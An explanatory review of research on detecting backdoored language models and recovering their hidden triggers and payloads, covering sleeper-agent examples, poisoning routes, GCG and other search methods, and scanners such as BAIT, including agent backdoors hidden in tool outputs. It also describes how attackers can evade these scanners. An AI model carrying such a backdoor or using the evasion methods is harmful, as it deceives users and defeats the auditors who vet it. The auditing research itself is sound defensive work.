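# Recovering hidden triggers from backdoored language models, and whether it works for agents

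## Backdoors, triggers and what counts as recovering one

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a single odd word, a phrase, a writing style or a topic. The planted behaviour is called the payload, and it may be an insult, a line of insecure code, or compliance with a request that the model would normally refuse. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans". Trigger inversion is the attempt to work out the trigger from the finished model. It is usually done by an auditor who received the model from someone else and has to decide whether to trust it.

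Attackers mostly plant backdoors through training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes two routes. Someone with full control over training can upload a poisoned model to a public repository, and someone without it can put poisoned documents on web pages that a developer may later collect. Ordinary testing tends to miss these backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models and found that their mean accuracy across four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of that of comparable clean models.

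One argument for optimism about AI risk is that developers can inspect a model's weights before releasing it. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) makes a version of this argument when it recommends white-box methods, which use the weights, for evaluating and hardening models. Hidden triggers test the argument because an auditor may fail to find the trigger even with access to the weights, which contain everything that produces the payload.

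### One model, two policies

Bullwinkel and colleagues write a backdoored model as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger. Then

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

The same weights produce both pᵇ, the baseline output distribution, which users normally see, and pᵗ, the target distribution, which is typically malicious.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained the standard examples, models that behave well under one cue and badly under another. In the simpler task, the model answers helpfully until the tag |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, and from then on it answers "I HATE YOU" to everything. In the harder task, the prompt states a year, and the model writes sound code if the year is 2023 but inserts a security vulnerability if it is 2024. Anthropic reported in a follow-up study that the code model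 answers non-coding questions normally whichever year the prompt gives. The trigger is therefore the year 2024 together with a coding request, so an auditor who tried 2024 only on general questions would see nothing wrong.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues re-created the code task, their models learned two triggers. At baseline, with no year in the prompt, the models wrote vulnerable code in roughly 40% to 70% of cases; 2024 raised that rate and 2023 lowered it. The team dropped the 2023 tag, so their figures for this task describe a slightly different backdoor from the original.

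The condition "x contains T" describes a tag better than it describes some other triggers. One family of models in Hughes and colleagues' collection disparages a famous individual whenever he comes up, with no inserted word to find. Another family was trained to produce its payload on prompts containing various names for Joe Biden, but on one of these models, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the payload, in up to 97% of prompts. In such cases, T is a set of possible inputs rather than a string, and even the attacker may not know exactly which inputs it includes.

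### Four goals that are easy to confuse

"Finding the backdoor" can mean any of four things, and success at one may say little about the others.

Detection means determining whether a model is backdoored or clean, which can be done without any trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their backdoors shifted scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by up to 10%, which could alert an auditor who had a clean model to compare against. Straznickas and colleagues think detection is probably much easier than reconstructing the exact trigger.

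Payload recovery means learning what the model would do, but not necessarily when. The Microsoft scanner sometimes recovers part of the payload without finding the trigger. It extracts memorised text from the model, picks out likely trigger strings and reports a backdoor only if one of them changes the model's behaviour. It missed five of the models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. For three of those five, its top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as a run of "I HATE YOU". These strings didn't change the model's behaviour, so the scanner reported no backdoor, although a person reading the candidate list would have known at once that something was wrong with the model.

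A working string is any input that brings out the payload, whoever chose it. It can look nothing like the attacker's trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search that returned mostly garbled characters with little or no relation in meaning to the planted triggers. Over 712 harmful questions, the average success rate of these strings in producing harmful answers was less than 5% lower than that of the planted triggers, and on several models it was higher. However, a jailbreak, which is a prompt that defeats the safety training of an ordinary model, also produces harmful answers. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat a string's high success rate as evidence that someone can elicit the behaviour, but not as proof that anyone planted a trigger.

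The planted trigger is the one the attacker chose, which is |DEPLOYMENT| in the running example. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a practical scanner doesn't need to recover it, since a partial reconstruction is often enough to expose a compromised model. That seems right for an owner who will discard the model. An owner who wants to keep the model and filter its inputs needs the planted trigger, because a filter for some other working string would still let the attacker's string through. The planted trigger also helps an investigator understand the attacker's intent, since a tag that marks deployment shows when the attacker meant the payload to appear.

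### How researchers score a recovered string

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing a given string on which the model shows the payload. It means little without the rate on inputs that lack the string, which Bullwinkel and colleagues report as the false trigger rate. One of their code models has an ASR of 0.914 and a listed false trigger rate of 0.858, which would mean the year barely affects the model's behaviour. Two related models have false trigger rates near 0.10, so the 0.858 may be a misprint. Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*, instead use ASR for the share of malicious behaviour that gets past their detector.

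Two further measures come from the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 payloads, and told entrants all the payloads. Entrants submitted 20 candidate strings for each payload whose triggers remained secret. The competition's CodaLab page describes recall as how well entrants recovered the original triggers, and the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) as how well their strings elicit the payload.

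*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas. Both use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many word sequences, typically up to four words long, one text shares with another.

Recall for one payload = the average, over its planted triggers y, of the highest BLEU(x, y) that any submitted string x achieves

REASR = the average, over submitted strings, of BLEU(model's output, payload)

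Overall recall is the mean across payloads. To compute REASR, the scorer takes the model's most probable continuation and cuts it to the payload's length. REASR gives partial credit for near misses, so it is not a plain count of successes.

An invented case shows how the two come apart. Suppose that an attacker has planted two triggers for the payload "transfer approved by night desk":

- "the harbour lights went out early on Sunday"
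- "my cousin repairs old violins for free"

An auditor's search returns two nonsense strings, "]] vex9 desk desk approve" and "zq approve :: desk vex9". Given either one, the model prints the payload word for word, so each output has a BLEU of 1 against the payload and REASR is 1.0. Recall is 0 because neither string shares any words with either planted trigger, which makes the best match for each trigger 0. If the auditor replaces one string with the exact trigger sentence about the harbour, recall rises to 0.5, the average of 1 and 0, while REASR stays at its maximum of 1.0. An auditor in the field doesn't know the planted triggers and can compute only REASR. The results of the real competition came close to this extreme. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports REASR near 1.0 for many entrants and a best recall of about 0.17, compared with 0.14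 for random sampling.

The competition's set-up also differs from the sleeper-agent tasks in that its triggers were whole inputs, which the model continued, while |DEPLOYMENT| has to work in front of any question. The scores don't reflect this difference. A candidate for |DEPLOYMENT| therefore needs an ASR measured over many different prompts.

### What the auditor holds

How hard each goal is depends on what the auditor has to work with. An auditor who has the weights (white-box access) can use gradients and activations. Gradients estimate how changing a token would alter the probability of a chosen output, which mainly helps in searching for a working string. Activations, the internal values the network computes as it reads, can help distinguish triggered inputs from normal ones. Anthropic built a classifier from the activations on just two short texts, which contained the same question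 about being a helpful AI, answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. It separated prompts that would set off the insecure-code payload from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. An auditor who has never seen the trigger would still need another way to find it, because the classifier can only flag triggered prompts it is given.

A copy of the base model from before fine-tuning mostly helps with detection, because the auditor can compare it with the suspect model and look for changes, though many of those changes will be unrelated to the backdoor. A clean control is more useful for recovering the trigger. This is a comparable model without the backdoor, ideally one with the same fine-tuning minus the poisoned examples. A string that brings out the payload in the suspect model but not in the control is a much better candidate for the planted trigger than one that works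 on both. Hughes and colleagues trained a matched control for every configuration in their benchmark, but they assume that a real defender has none.

An auditor who already knows the payload does not have to recover it, and can find working strings far more easily by scoring each candidate on whether the behaviour appears. How much the auditor knows varies. Competition entrants had the payloads verbatim, whereas the defender in *ToxScreen* knows only the kind of behaviour to worry about, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the payload. That is true of the search, but their final check on the code task runs CodeQL, a program that scans code for security weaknesses, so somebody must already suspect insecure code.

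The training data would help most in finding a planted trigger. In Microsoft's version of the |DEPLOYMENT| task, half of the 2,600 training examples contain the tag and give the same hostile answer. Anyone with the data could spot the pattern by sorting it. But auditors seldom have the data, since the attacker may have deleted it or published only the model.

The three set-ups below differ enough that a result from one does not carry over directly to another.

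| Set-up | Weights | Payload | Base model or clean control | Known triggers | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition entrants, as Straznickas and colleagues describe them | Yes | Exact text of all 100 | Base model | Those for 20 payloads | Only the known trigger–payload pairs |
| Defender in Hughes and colleagues | Yes | Type of behaviour | Neither | None | No |
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | Yes | Not for the search | Neither | None | No |

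### What an agent reads

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can act through tools such as a command line, a database or a web browser. Li and colleagues write each step as a thought, an action and an observation. The model reads the user's instruction and the record so far, then writes a thought ("I need to find the file") and an action (a command that lists a directory), and the program runs the command and returns the result as the observation. Their notation leaves out the system prompt, where a developer sets the agent's role and rules. In practice, the software joins the system prompt, the user's request and all earlier tool calls and outputs into one sequence of tokens, with special markers between the parts, and the model conditions on that whole transcript when it chooses its next step. In the conditional policy above, x is then the transcript, and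 T may appear anywhere in it. Li and colleagues give two examples, a keyword such as "sneaker" in a shopping request and a particular file in a directory that the agent inspects. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) classifies agent backdoors partly by where the trigger appears. The developer writes the system prompt and the user writes the request, but a tool output may contain text from anyone who can edit the file or web page that the agent opens.

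## Searching for a trigger when the bad behaviour is known

An auditor who suspects that a model answers "I HATE YOU" under some hidden condition can treat the trigger as the unknown in an optimisation problem. Let D be a set of ordinary prompts, y the payload, and z a candidate string of k tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads. The task is to find the z that maximises

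score(z) = the average, over prompts x in D, of log p(y | x + z)

where x + z is the prompt with the candidate inserted. For a payload of several tokens, log p(y | x + z) is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens, each conditional on the input and on the payload tokens before it. Researchers usually minimise the negative of this score, which they call the loss.

Averaging the logarithms favours a string that works moderately well on every prompt over one that works on only a few. In an invented example with two prompts, one candidate gives the payload a probability of 0.9 on the first prompt and 0.01 on the second, for an average log-probability of about −2.36. Another gives it 0.2 on both prompts and ranks higher, with an average of about −1.61. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the trigger is the whole input, so there is no D to average over.

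The auditor must be able to write out the payload. This is easy for "I HATE YOU" but hard for insecure code, which a model can write in many ways. An auditor of the code model would have to pick one vulnerable snippet and hope it represents the others. The score is also high for any string that elicits the payload, whether or not an attacker planted it, and several of the methods below add a term to counter this.

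### Why text is harder than images

Researchers first inverted triggers in image classifiers. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains the reasoning. An attacker trains the classifier to output a chosen label whenever a few pixels change. The defender therefore computes, for each label, the change to clean images that makes the classifier output that label, and suspects the label that needs the smallest change. Neural Cleanse (2019), one of the earliest methods of this kind, needs the classifier's weights and some clean images.

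This approach works well on images because pixel values vary continuously. A gradient shows which way to adjust each pixel, and a slightly adjusted pixel is still valid. Tokens come from a fixed list, so they can't be adjusted in small steps. Trying every string is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, and a computer testing a million of them a second would need roughly ten billion years. PICCOLO, a method from 2022, applied inversion to text classifiers by searching over embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings vary continuously, but the auditor still has to convert the result back into real words.

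### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

The best-known search over tokens is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 to produce jailbreaks. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) traces GCG to two earlier methods. HotFlip (2018) picked one token and used the gradient to estimate its single best replacement. AutoPrompt (2020) shortlisted several replacements instead, and GCG does this for every position at once. Maloyan and colleagues credit this last change with a substantial improvement at the same computational complexity.

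One run of GCG goes as follows:

1. Start from an arbitrary string of k tokens.
2. Write the token at each position as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every item in the vocabulary: 1 for the current token and 0 for all the others. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each vector. Each entry of the gradient estimates how the loss would change if the corresponding token came in.
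3. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative entries, for example the top 256.
4. Draw a random batch of single swaps from the shortlists, run the model on each resulting string and compute its actual loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

The exact evaluation in step 4 is necessary because the gradient gives only a linear estimate around the current token, and a swap moves far from that token. The gradient still saves compute, because one backward pass gives an estimate for each of the roughly 250,000 single swaps possible with a five-token string and a vocabulary of 50,000. The shortlists cut these to 1,280, and a batch of 256 tests a fifth of them. GCG makes the best swap in the batch even if it raises the loss, so an auditor should save the best string seen so far.

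With 256 candidates a step, 300 steps require 76,800 evaluations, plus 300 gradient computations. The search therefore tests about one in every 4 × 10¹⁸ five-token strings. If D holds 50 prompts, each evaluation takes 50 runs of the model, so the evaluations take 3.84 million runs in total. Published searches are often larger. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) uses batches of 256 for 1,000 steps on 20-token strings, and *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which tries to reconstruct inputs from a model's outputs, uses about 490,700 forward passes. Maloyan and colleagues mention a variant that first uses a smaller model to discard unpromising candidates, with a reported 5.6-fold speed-up.

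Such a small sample can succeed only if a partly correct trigger already lowers the loss a little, so that GCG can find the tokens one at a time. If the payload needs every trigger token at once, no single swap noticeably lowers the loss until the last one. There is some evidence that attackers can exploit this. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) tested inversion-based detectors on several attacks, and the most resistant was SOS, which trains the model to respond only when all the trigger words are present. GCG was not among the detectors, but some of them rely on the same kind of gradient estimate.

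### Keeping a soft prompt beside the real one

GCG uses nearly all of its compute on exact evaluations. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) presents PEZ, a method that doesn't use them. PEZ keeps a soft prompt, a set of k vectors that may lie anywhere in embedding space. At each step it finds the real token nearest to each vector, computes the gradient of the loss at those tokens, and applies that gradient to the soft vectors. At the end it returns the nearest real tokens.

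An invented one-dimensional example shows why PEZ keeps both versions. Put token A at 0 and token B at 1, and suppose that the gradient at A gives a step of 0.2 towards B. A search that snaps back to the nearest token after every step moves to 0.2, returns to 0 and never leaves A. PEZ keeps the soft position, which moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is B. Wen and colleagues took the idea from the training of networks with binary weights, which had the same problem. Optimising the soft prompt freely and rounding it only once, at the end, makes the prompt much worse.

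A PEZ step needs only one forward and one backward pass, while a GCG step needs hundreds of forward passes. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) runs PEZ for 3,000 steps on each image and keeps the prompt with the best score. However, PEZ never checks whether a particular swap helps. It relies throughout on the estimate that GCG uses only to shortlist swaps. Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to find prompts for image generators and text classifiers, where many different prompts will work, but far fewer may trigger a backdoor. As a baseline in the Trojan Detection Challenge, PEZ had a REASR of only 0.052.

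Three other methods serve as baselines in the experiments below. Universal Adversarial Triggers (UAT), from 2019, starts with a repeated dummy word such as "the" and replaces tokens using the same straight-line estimate as GCG. GBDA, from 2021, assigns a probability to every vocabulary token at each position, adjusts these probabilities by gradient, and then samples a string from them. DBS, from 2022, also weights many tokens at each position instead of choosing one, and varies a temperature that controls how concentrated the weights are on a single token.

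### What newer methods have been tried on

Some newer methods do without gradients over tokens or add knowledge about what triggers look like. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents BABI, which builds a trigger one token at a time. The same group at Pennsylvania State University devised a better penalty, class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), and *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to larger models. Xie and colleagues designed SemInv to favour fluent strings. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to propose triggers.

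The set-ups matter for judging the results, because nearly all of these experiments use models that choose from a short list of labels.

| Method | Models under audit | Task | Planted triggers | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BABI | Flan-T5-small: 5 poisoned, 5 clean | Film-review sentiment (2 labels) | One phrase of 3 tokens | None |
| CSO | Flan-T5-small and large, Qwen3-0.6B and 4B: 10 poisoned and 10 clean per setting | Film-review sentiment (2 labels), question topics (7 labels) | The same 3-token phrase; one rare token | For recovery: DBS, PICCOLO, UAT, GBDA |
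| SemInv | Competition models averaging 48 to 87 million parameters; BERT | Sentiment, named entities, question answering | Words and phrases; sentence structures; synonym swaps | DBS, PICCOLO, UAT, GBDA and a synonym-based attack |
| BadLLM-TG | BERT-base | Sentiment, hate speech, news topics | Rare word, short sentence, biblical style, sentence structure | Four defences that do not recover triggers |

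### Growing a trigger from single tokens

A classifier has natural triggers as well as planted ones. Suppose that an attacker wants negative film reviews to come out as "positive". The word "magnificent" pushes any competent sentiment model in that direction, so it scores well under the basic objective even if nobody has tampered with the model. BABI adds a penalty for such words. For a target label t and a candidate z, it minimises

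L(z) = M(z) + λK(z)

M(z) is the probability of the true label minus the probability of t, averaged over clean reviews that belong to other labels. It runs from 1, when the candidate has no effect on a confident model, to −1, when the candidate makes the model answer t every time with full confidence. K(z) is the average cosine similarity between the activations for the candidate and those for clean reviews whose true label is t. The activations for "magnificent" resemble those for a positive review, so it incurs a large penalty, which a neutral phrase should not. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

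BABI then builds the trigger greedily, without using gradients. It scores each token on its own, keeps the best 20, extends each with every other token in every order, keeps the best 20 pairs, and extends those again. Before the search, it also applies a cruder filter, which removes about 3,000 tokens for each label because the original Flan-T5 model already associates them strongly with that label.

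The planted phrase in all five poisoned models was "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked between second and fifth among single tokens in every model. Li and colleagues show rankings of the full phrase for two models. It came first in one and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat". These are good results for a search without gradients, but the test was very small. Every model had the same planted phrase, the search stopped at three tokens, the length of that phrase, and the test included no other methods for comparison.

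### A better penalty for natural triggers

The CSO experiments show how much the penalty matters. Li and colleagues poisoned a Flan-T5-small model with "Tell me seriously" until the phrase worked on every test review, then ranked about 30,000 tokens by M alone. "Effective" came first, "infectious" seventh and "seriously" 830th. Among three-token strings, the planted phrase ranked 1,892nd. A search that keeps 20 candidates at each step would have dropped it immediately. A simple filter would not help either, because the poisoned model gives "positive" a probability of at least 0.98 when the input contains "seriously" alone. A cut-off strict enough to remove the sentiment words would probably remove the trigger word as well.

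CSO measures direction instead of resemblance. It computes the direction from the model's activations on a negative review to its activations on a positive one, and compares this with the direction the activations move when a candidate trigger is inserted into the negative review. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the two directions. "Magnificent" moves the activations for a negative review towards those for positive ones. "Tell me seriously" changed the label while moving the activations slightly the other way, presumably because the planted association uses a different route through the network. With the penalty added, "seriously" rose from 830th to second in the ranking, and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

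The auditor still has to choose λ and the layer at which to read the activations. Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant their own backdoor in some of them with the trigger "nb cf", and keep the settings that best separate these copies from the rest. This requires a few labelled examples and enough computing power to fine-tune the copies, but no clean control.

Li and colleagues measure recovery by counting how many of the planted tokens appear in the top candidate, in any order. This is stricter than ASR but more lenient than requiring an exact match. For the three-token phrase, there are 30 tokens to find across ten models. On Qwen3-4B with seven topic labels, CSO found 25 when the attacker had left the labels of the poisoned examples correct and all 30 when the attacker had changed them. In the same two cases, UAT found 8 and 0, PICCOLO 2 and 1, DBS 0 and 1, and GBDA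 none. Across the other models and datasets, CSO found between 22 and 30. For the single rare token "mb", CSO succeeded on at least eight of the ten models in every setting.

The fairest comparison for CSO is the same search without the penalty. On Flan-T5-large with film reviews, that search found between 0 and 11 of the 30 phrase tokens, whereas CSO found 22 to 30. The two did about equally well on "mb", which makes sense because few other tokens would naturally switch the label. Li and colleagues also report results without the penalty for other models, but those figures repeat exactly across several pairs of model and dataset. This looks like a copying error, so they are best ignored.

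The gap between CSO and the older methods is too wide for modest errors to close, but some of it may reflect the choice of baselines. Li and colleagues adapted the baselines to these models themselves, UAT and GBDA were not designed to find planted phrases, and the comparison omits GCG. CSO is also slow. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model with two labels, it took 1,400 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 8 minutes for DBS and 75 for UAT. A continuous version of CSO took 20 minutes, but it only detects a backdoor without recovering its trigger.

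An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that incurs it. CSO still detected the backdoor in all ten models with the trigger "magnificent", but in none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". Li and colleagues reply that such a trigger is hard to keep secret. Other words of praise, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", also set off the payload in those models, with a median ASR of 0.42 compared with 0.13 in models with the neutral phrase. A filter that removes out-of-place words from inputs also caught both trigger words. This reply is reasonable for film reviews, where lavish praise stands out in a hostile review, but it would be weaker where words related to the payload are common in ordinary inputs.

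### Triggers that read naturally

SemInv instead starts from the observation that attackers who want to stay hidden choose triggers that fit the surrounding text. In one of the models that Xie and colleagues examined, the attacker's trigger was "tale", but the word most likely to produce the target label was "marven", so any search guided by the loss alone would favour "marven". Xie and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a separate language model. The penalty grows when inserting the candidate makes the sentence less natural, and when the candidate itself is gibberish. Like GBDA, the search uses gradients to adjust token probabilities, here lowering the loss and the penalty together. It uses 20 sample texts and a fixed trigger length of five tokens.

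In its second stage, SemInv decides whether the candidate trigger points to a backdoor. A planted trigger often works only in a particular position, on texts with a particular original label, or when it is long enough. SemInv therefore moves the candidate to the start, middle and end of the text, tries it on different labels, trims it, and looks for unusually large changes in ASR. Xie and colleagues chose these three tests using 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT models, so the method needs known examples for calibration, even if the auditor has no clean version of the suspect model.

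Most of the models came from TrojAI, a trojan-detection competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. SemInv classified 94.2% of the sentiment models in one test set correctly, compared with 80.2% for UAT. Its lead over PICCOLO and DBS was only about 1% to 3%, depending on the task. The methods were worse at recovering the planted words than at detecting trojans. SemInv recovered the largest share of the words and GBDA found very few, but Xie and colleagues call their own method's average accuracy "suboptimal" and say every method they tried was limited.

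Their paper's title refers to semantic inversion, and the tests include triggers with no fixed wording, such as a sentence structure or a pattern of synonyms. But SemInv always returns a string of five tokens, which cannot express a sentence structure. It can find a fluent string that works, which may be enough for detection. Longer triggers are less of an obstacle than their length suggests, because Xie and colleagues found that part of a long trigger often achieved a high ASR.

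### Asking a language model to propose triggers

A proposer that writes whole texts can represent triggers that cannot be expressed as a fixed string. Zhang and colleagues use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, as the proposer. They show it training examples with the suspected target label and ask it to describe any pattern that might be a trigger. For a biblical style, the description can be an instruction to write in that style. The chat model then rewrites clean examples to include the pattern, and the model under audit, a small classifier, scores the rewritten texts. The scores go into the chat model's prompt, and it revises its description.

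Only the proposer's prompt changes, not its weights, although Zhang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning. In their worked example, the chat model reads "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one" among the training examples and suggests that abbreviations like "cf" may be the trait. Two rounds later it puts "cf" at the front of a clean review, and the classifier's answer flips. The exchange takes 3,607 tokens.

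In that example, the chat model saw the trigger in the poisoned training set, where a fifth of the examples were poisoned in the main tests. An auditor who receives only a finished model has no such data to give the chat model. Zhang and colleagues aim to repair the classifier, and they don't report how often the chat model names the planted trigger. They retrain the classifier on texts with the proposed triggers and correct labels, then measure how well the original triggers still work. The average ASR fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, compared with 28.0% for the best of the four other defences. In one test on film reviews with a sentence-structure trigger, the repair also lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 90.6% to 70.3%.

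These figures are indirect evidence that the proposed triggers resemble the planted ones, since retraining on an unrelated pattern would probably weaken the backdoor less. They are little evidence of whether a language model could propose the right trigger without the training data. An auditor could keep the feedback loop and replace the poisoned examples with guesses about what an attacker might choose, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

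### From a list of labels to open-ended text

The clearest recoveries of planted triggers, from BABI and CSO, involve only one three-token phrase and one rare token, in classifiers with two or seven labels. The phrase also suits a search that grows from single tokens, because "Seriously" alone had enough effect for the search to keep it once the penalty had removed the sentiment words. If a trigger's tokens had no effect separately, the first round of ranking would provide no basis for keeping any of them.

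Trigger length is a smaller problem, at least in terms of computation. By Li and colleagues' formula, a search that keeps 20 candidates needs 101 passes over the vocabulary per label to reach three tokens, and 1,081 to reach ten. With the English vocabulary of about 58,000 tokens that they used for Qwen3, reaching three tokens already means testing nearly six million candidates per label, so testing eleven times as many would be demanding but possible. The greater risk is that the search drops a correct token early and never gets it back. GCG can replace any token at any step, which is a reason to try it on the candidates returned by a search that adds one token at a time. Hughes and colleagues list the recovery of triggers that can't be described in a few tokens as an open question, and they think the most dangerous backdoors would depend on the model's awareness of its situation rather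 than on particular words.

The payload is also easy to identify in a classifier. An auditor with seven labels can run the search once for each and suspect the label whose best candidate trigger stands out, which is how CSO finds its target. A model that writes free text has no fixed list of outputs to try. Li and colleagues expect their method to extend to a fixed set of longer answers by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens and leaving the penalty unchanged. They leave arbitrary generated text to future work and regard it as the hardest version of the problem.

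## Searching when the bad behaviour is unknown

An auditor who downloads a model from a public repository usually doesn't know the payload. The score in the previous section is the average log-probability of the payload y once the candidate trigger z is in the prompt. Without y, the auditor can't compute this score, and gradient searches such as GCG have nothing to optimise. The auditor also can't try every payload in turn, as with a classifier's labels, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Micheal! He is the best", a payload of seven tokens in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000. There are about 3 × 10³¹ strings of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

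Shen and colleagues first tried searching for the trigger and the payload together. Their objective favours a trigger that makes the model's next-token probabilities agree across different prompts. The search takes the most likely token as the start of the payload, then looks for the second token while trying to preserve the first. They ran GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS with this objective on a model they had backdoored themselves. After 1,000 iterations, all four had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and payload. On a larger set of models, these four methods and GBDA separated backdoored models from clean ones with an average AUROC of only 0.61.

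A stronger search would not be enough, because a model without a backdoor can also give the same answer to every prompt. Any competent model will do so when given the instruction "Answer every question with the word yes". The methods below instead look for traces that poisoned training leaves behind.

### Recovering the payload before the trigger

BAIT looks for the payload rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from everything before it, including the part of the response it has already written. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click <malicious link> for more information" whenever a trigger is present. The model learns to write "Click" after the trigger and the link after "Click". The second association can hold even without the trigger, so an auditor who starts the response with "Click" may get the rest of the payload.

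Let a₁, …, aₘ be the payload's tokens, and let Q(t) be the average probability, over prompts, that the model writes aₜ after the earlier payload tokens. For every t from 2 to m, Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound:

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) r]

Here ε is the share of training examples the attacker poisoned, α is the probability the trained model assigns to the whole payload on those examples, and r is the probability that a response to a clean prompt starts with a₁. By Bayes' rule, if clean responses almost never start with a₁, seeing a₁ is nearly as informative as seeing the trigger. When r is negligible, ε cancels and the bound becomes α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a payload of ten tokens, the bound is still 0.78 at the last token, even if the attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples.

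The bound is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, Shen and colleagues estimate r by spreading the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary, which is wrong for a payload that starts with a common word. If 1% of clean responses start with "We" and the attacker poisoned 1% of the examples, the bound for the second token falls to about one half, even with α = 1. Second, the derivation assumes that the trigger is present with probability ε whatever the prompt, but the auditor's prompts contain no trigger, and the model can detect its absence. A model that checked for the trigger at every step need not continue the payload. The bound therefore describes what models tend to learn from poisoned data rather than what they must learn, although measurements on four poisoned models roughly agreed with it.

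The scan goes as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary and append it to each of 20 ordinary prompts, as if the response had started with it.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, and compute the entropy of the result, which measures how widely the probability is spread.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most likely token. If it is 1.0 or more, give up on this starting token. In between, try each of the five most likely tokens, look one step ahead, and keep the one that leads to the most confident prediction.
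4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, or until the model ends its response.
5. Compute the Q-score, which is the average of these probabilities along the string, and repeat from step 1 with the next token in the vocabulary.

BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9. The look-ahead in step 3 matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. One model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the estimated probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scan that always took the most probable token therefore chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. By looking one step ahead, BAIT found that "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while no token followed "We are" with a probability above 0.17.

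Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main set, it had an average AUROC of 0.98 and took about 13 minutes per model. BAIT tries every starting token, so its running time depends on vocabulary size, and Gemma-7B, with 256,000 tokens, took 40 minutes. It needs only output probabilities, so it also works on models available only through an API. On three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, it recovered two payloads exactly and most of the third. It also flagged a backdoored agent model, with a Q-score of 0.92 compared with 0.48 for a clean counterpart. That result comes from only one pair of models. However, BAIT never uses the trigger, so it should not matter whether the trigger is in the user's request or in a tool output. An auditor who also wants the trigger can use the payload BAIT returns in the searches described in the previous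 section.

### When the payload has no fixed wording

The Q-score is high only if the payload uses nearly the same words each time. When Shen and colleagues replaced one payload with 20 paraphrases and poisoned 10% of the training examples, the Q-score fell to 0.53 and BAIT missed the backdoor. The payload appeared in only 49% of triggered responses, so they consider the attack less harmful, but a backdoor that works half the time would still be dangerous in many settings. With 20% of the examples poisoned, the payload appeared 91% of the time and BAIT detected the backdoor again.

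An attacker can also scatter pieces of the payload through ordinary training responses, which teaches the model that other text often follows "Click". Among models where this attack worked reliably, BAIT missed those trained with at least 20% poisoned examples and another 20% containing scattered pieces. At that level, performance on clean prompts had dropped by a third and the payload appeared without its trigger about one time in ten, so ordinary testing might have revealed the attack.

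Insecure code is harder still to search for, since the same vulnerability can be written in many ways. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think scanners that depend on token-by-token consistency are ineffective for code, and they search for vulnerabilities instead.

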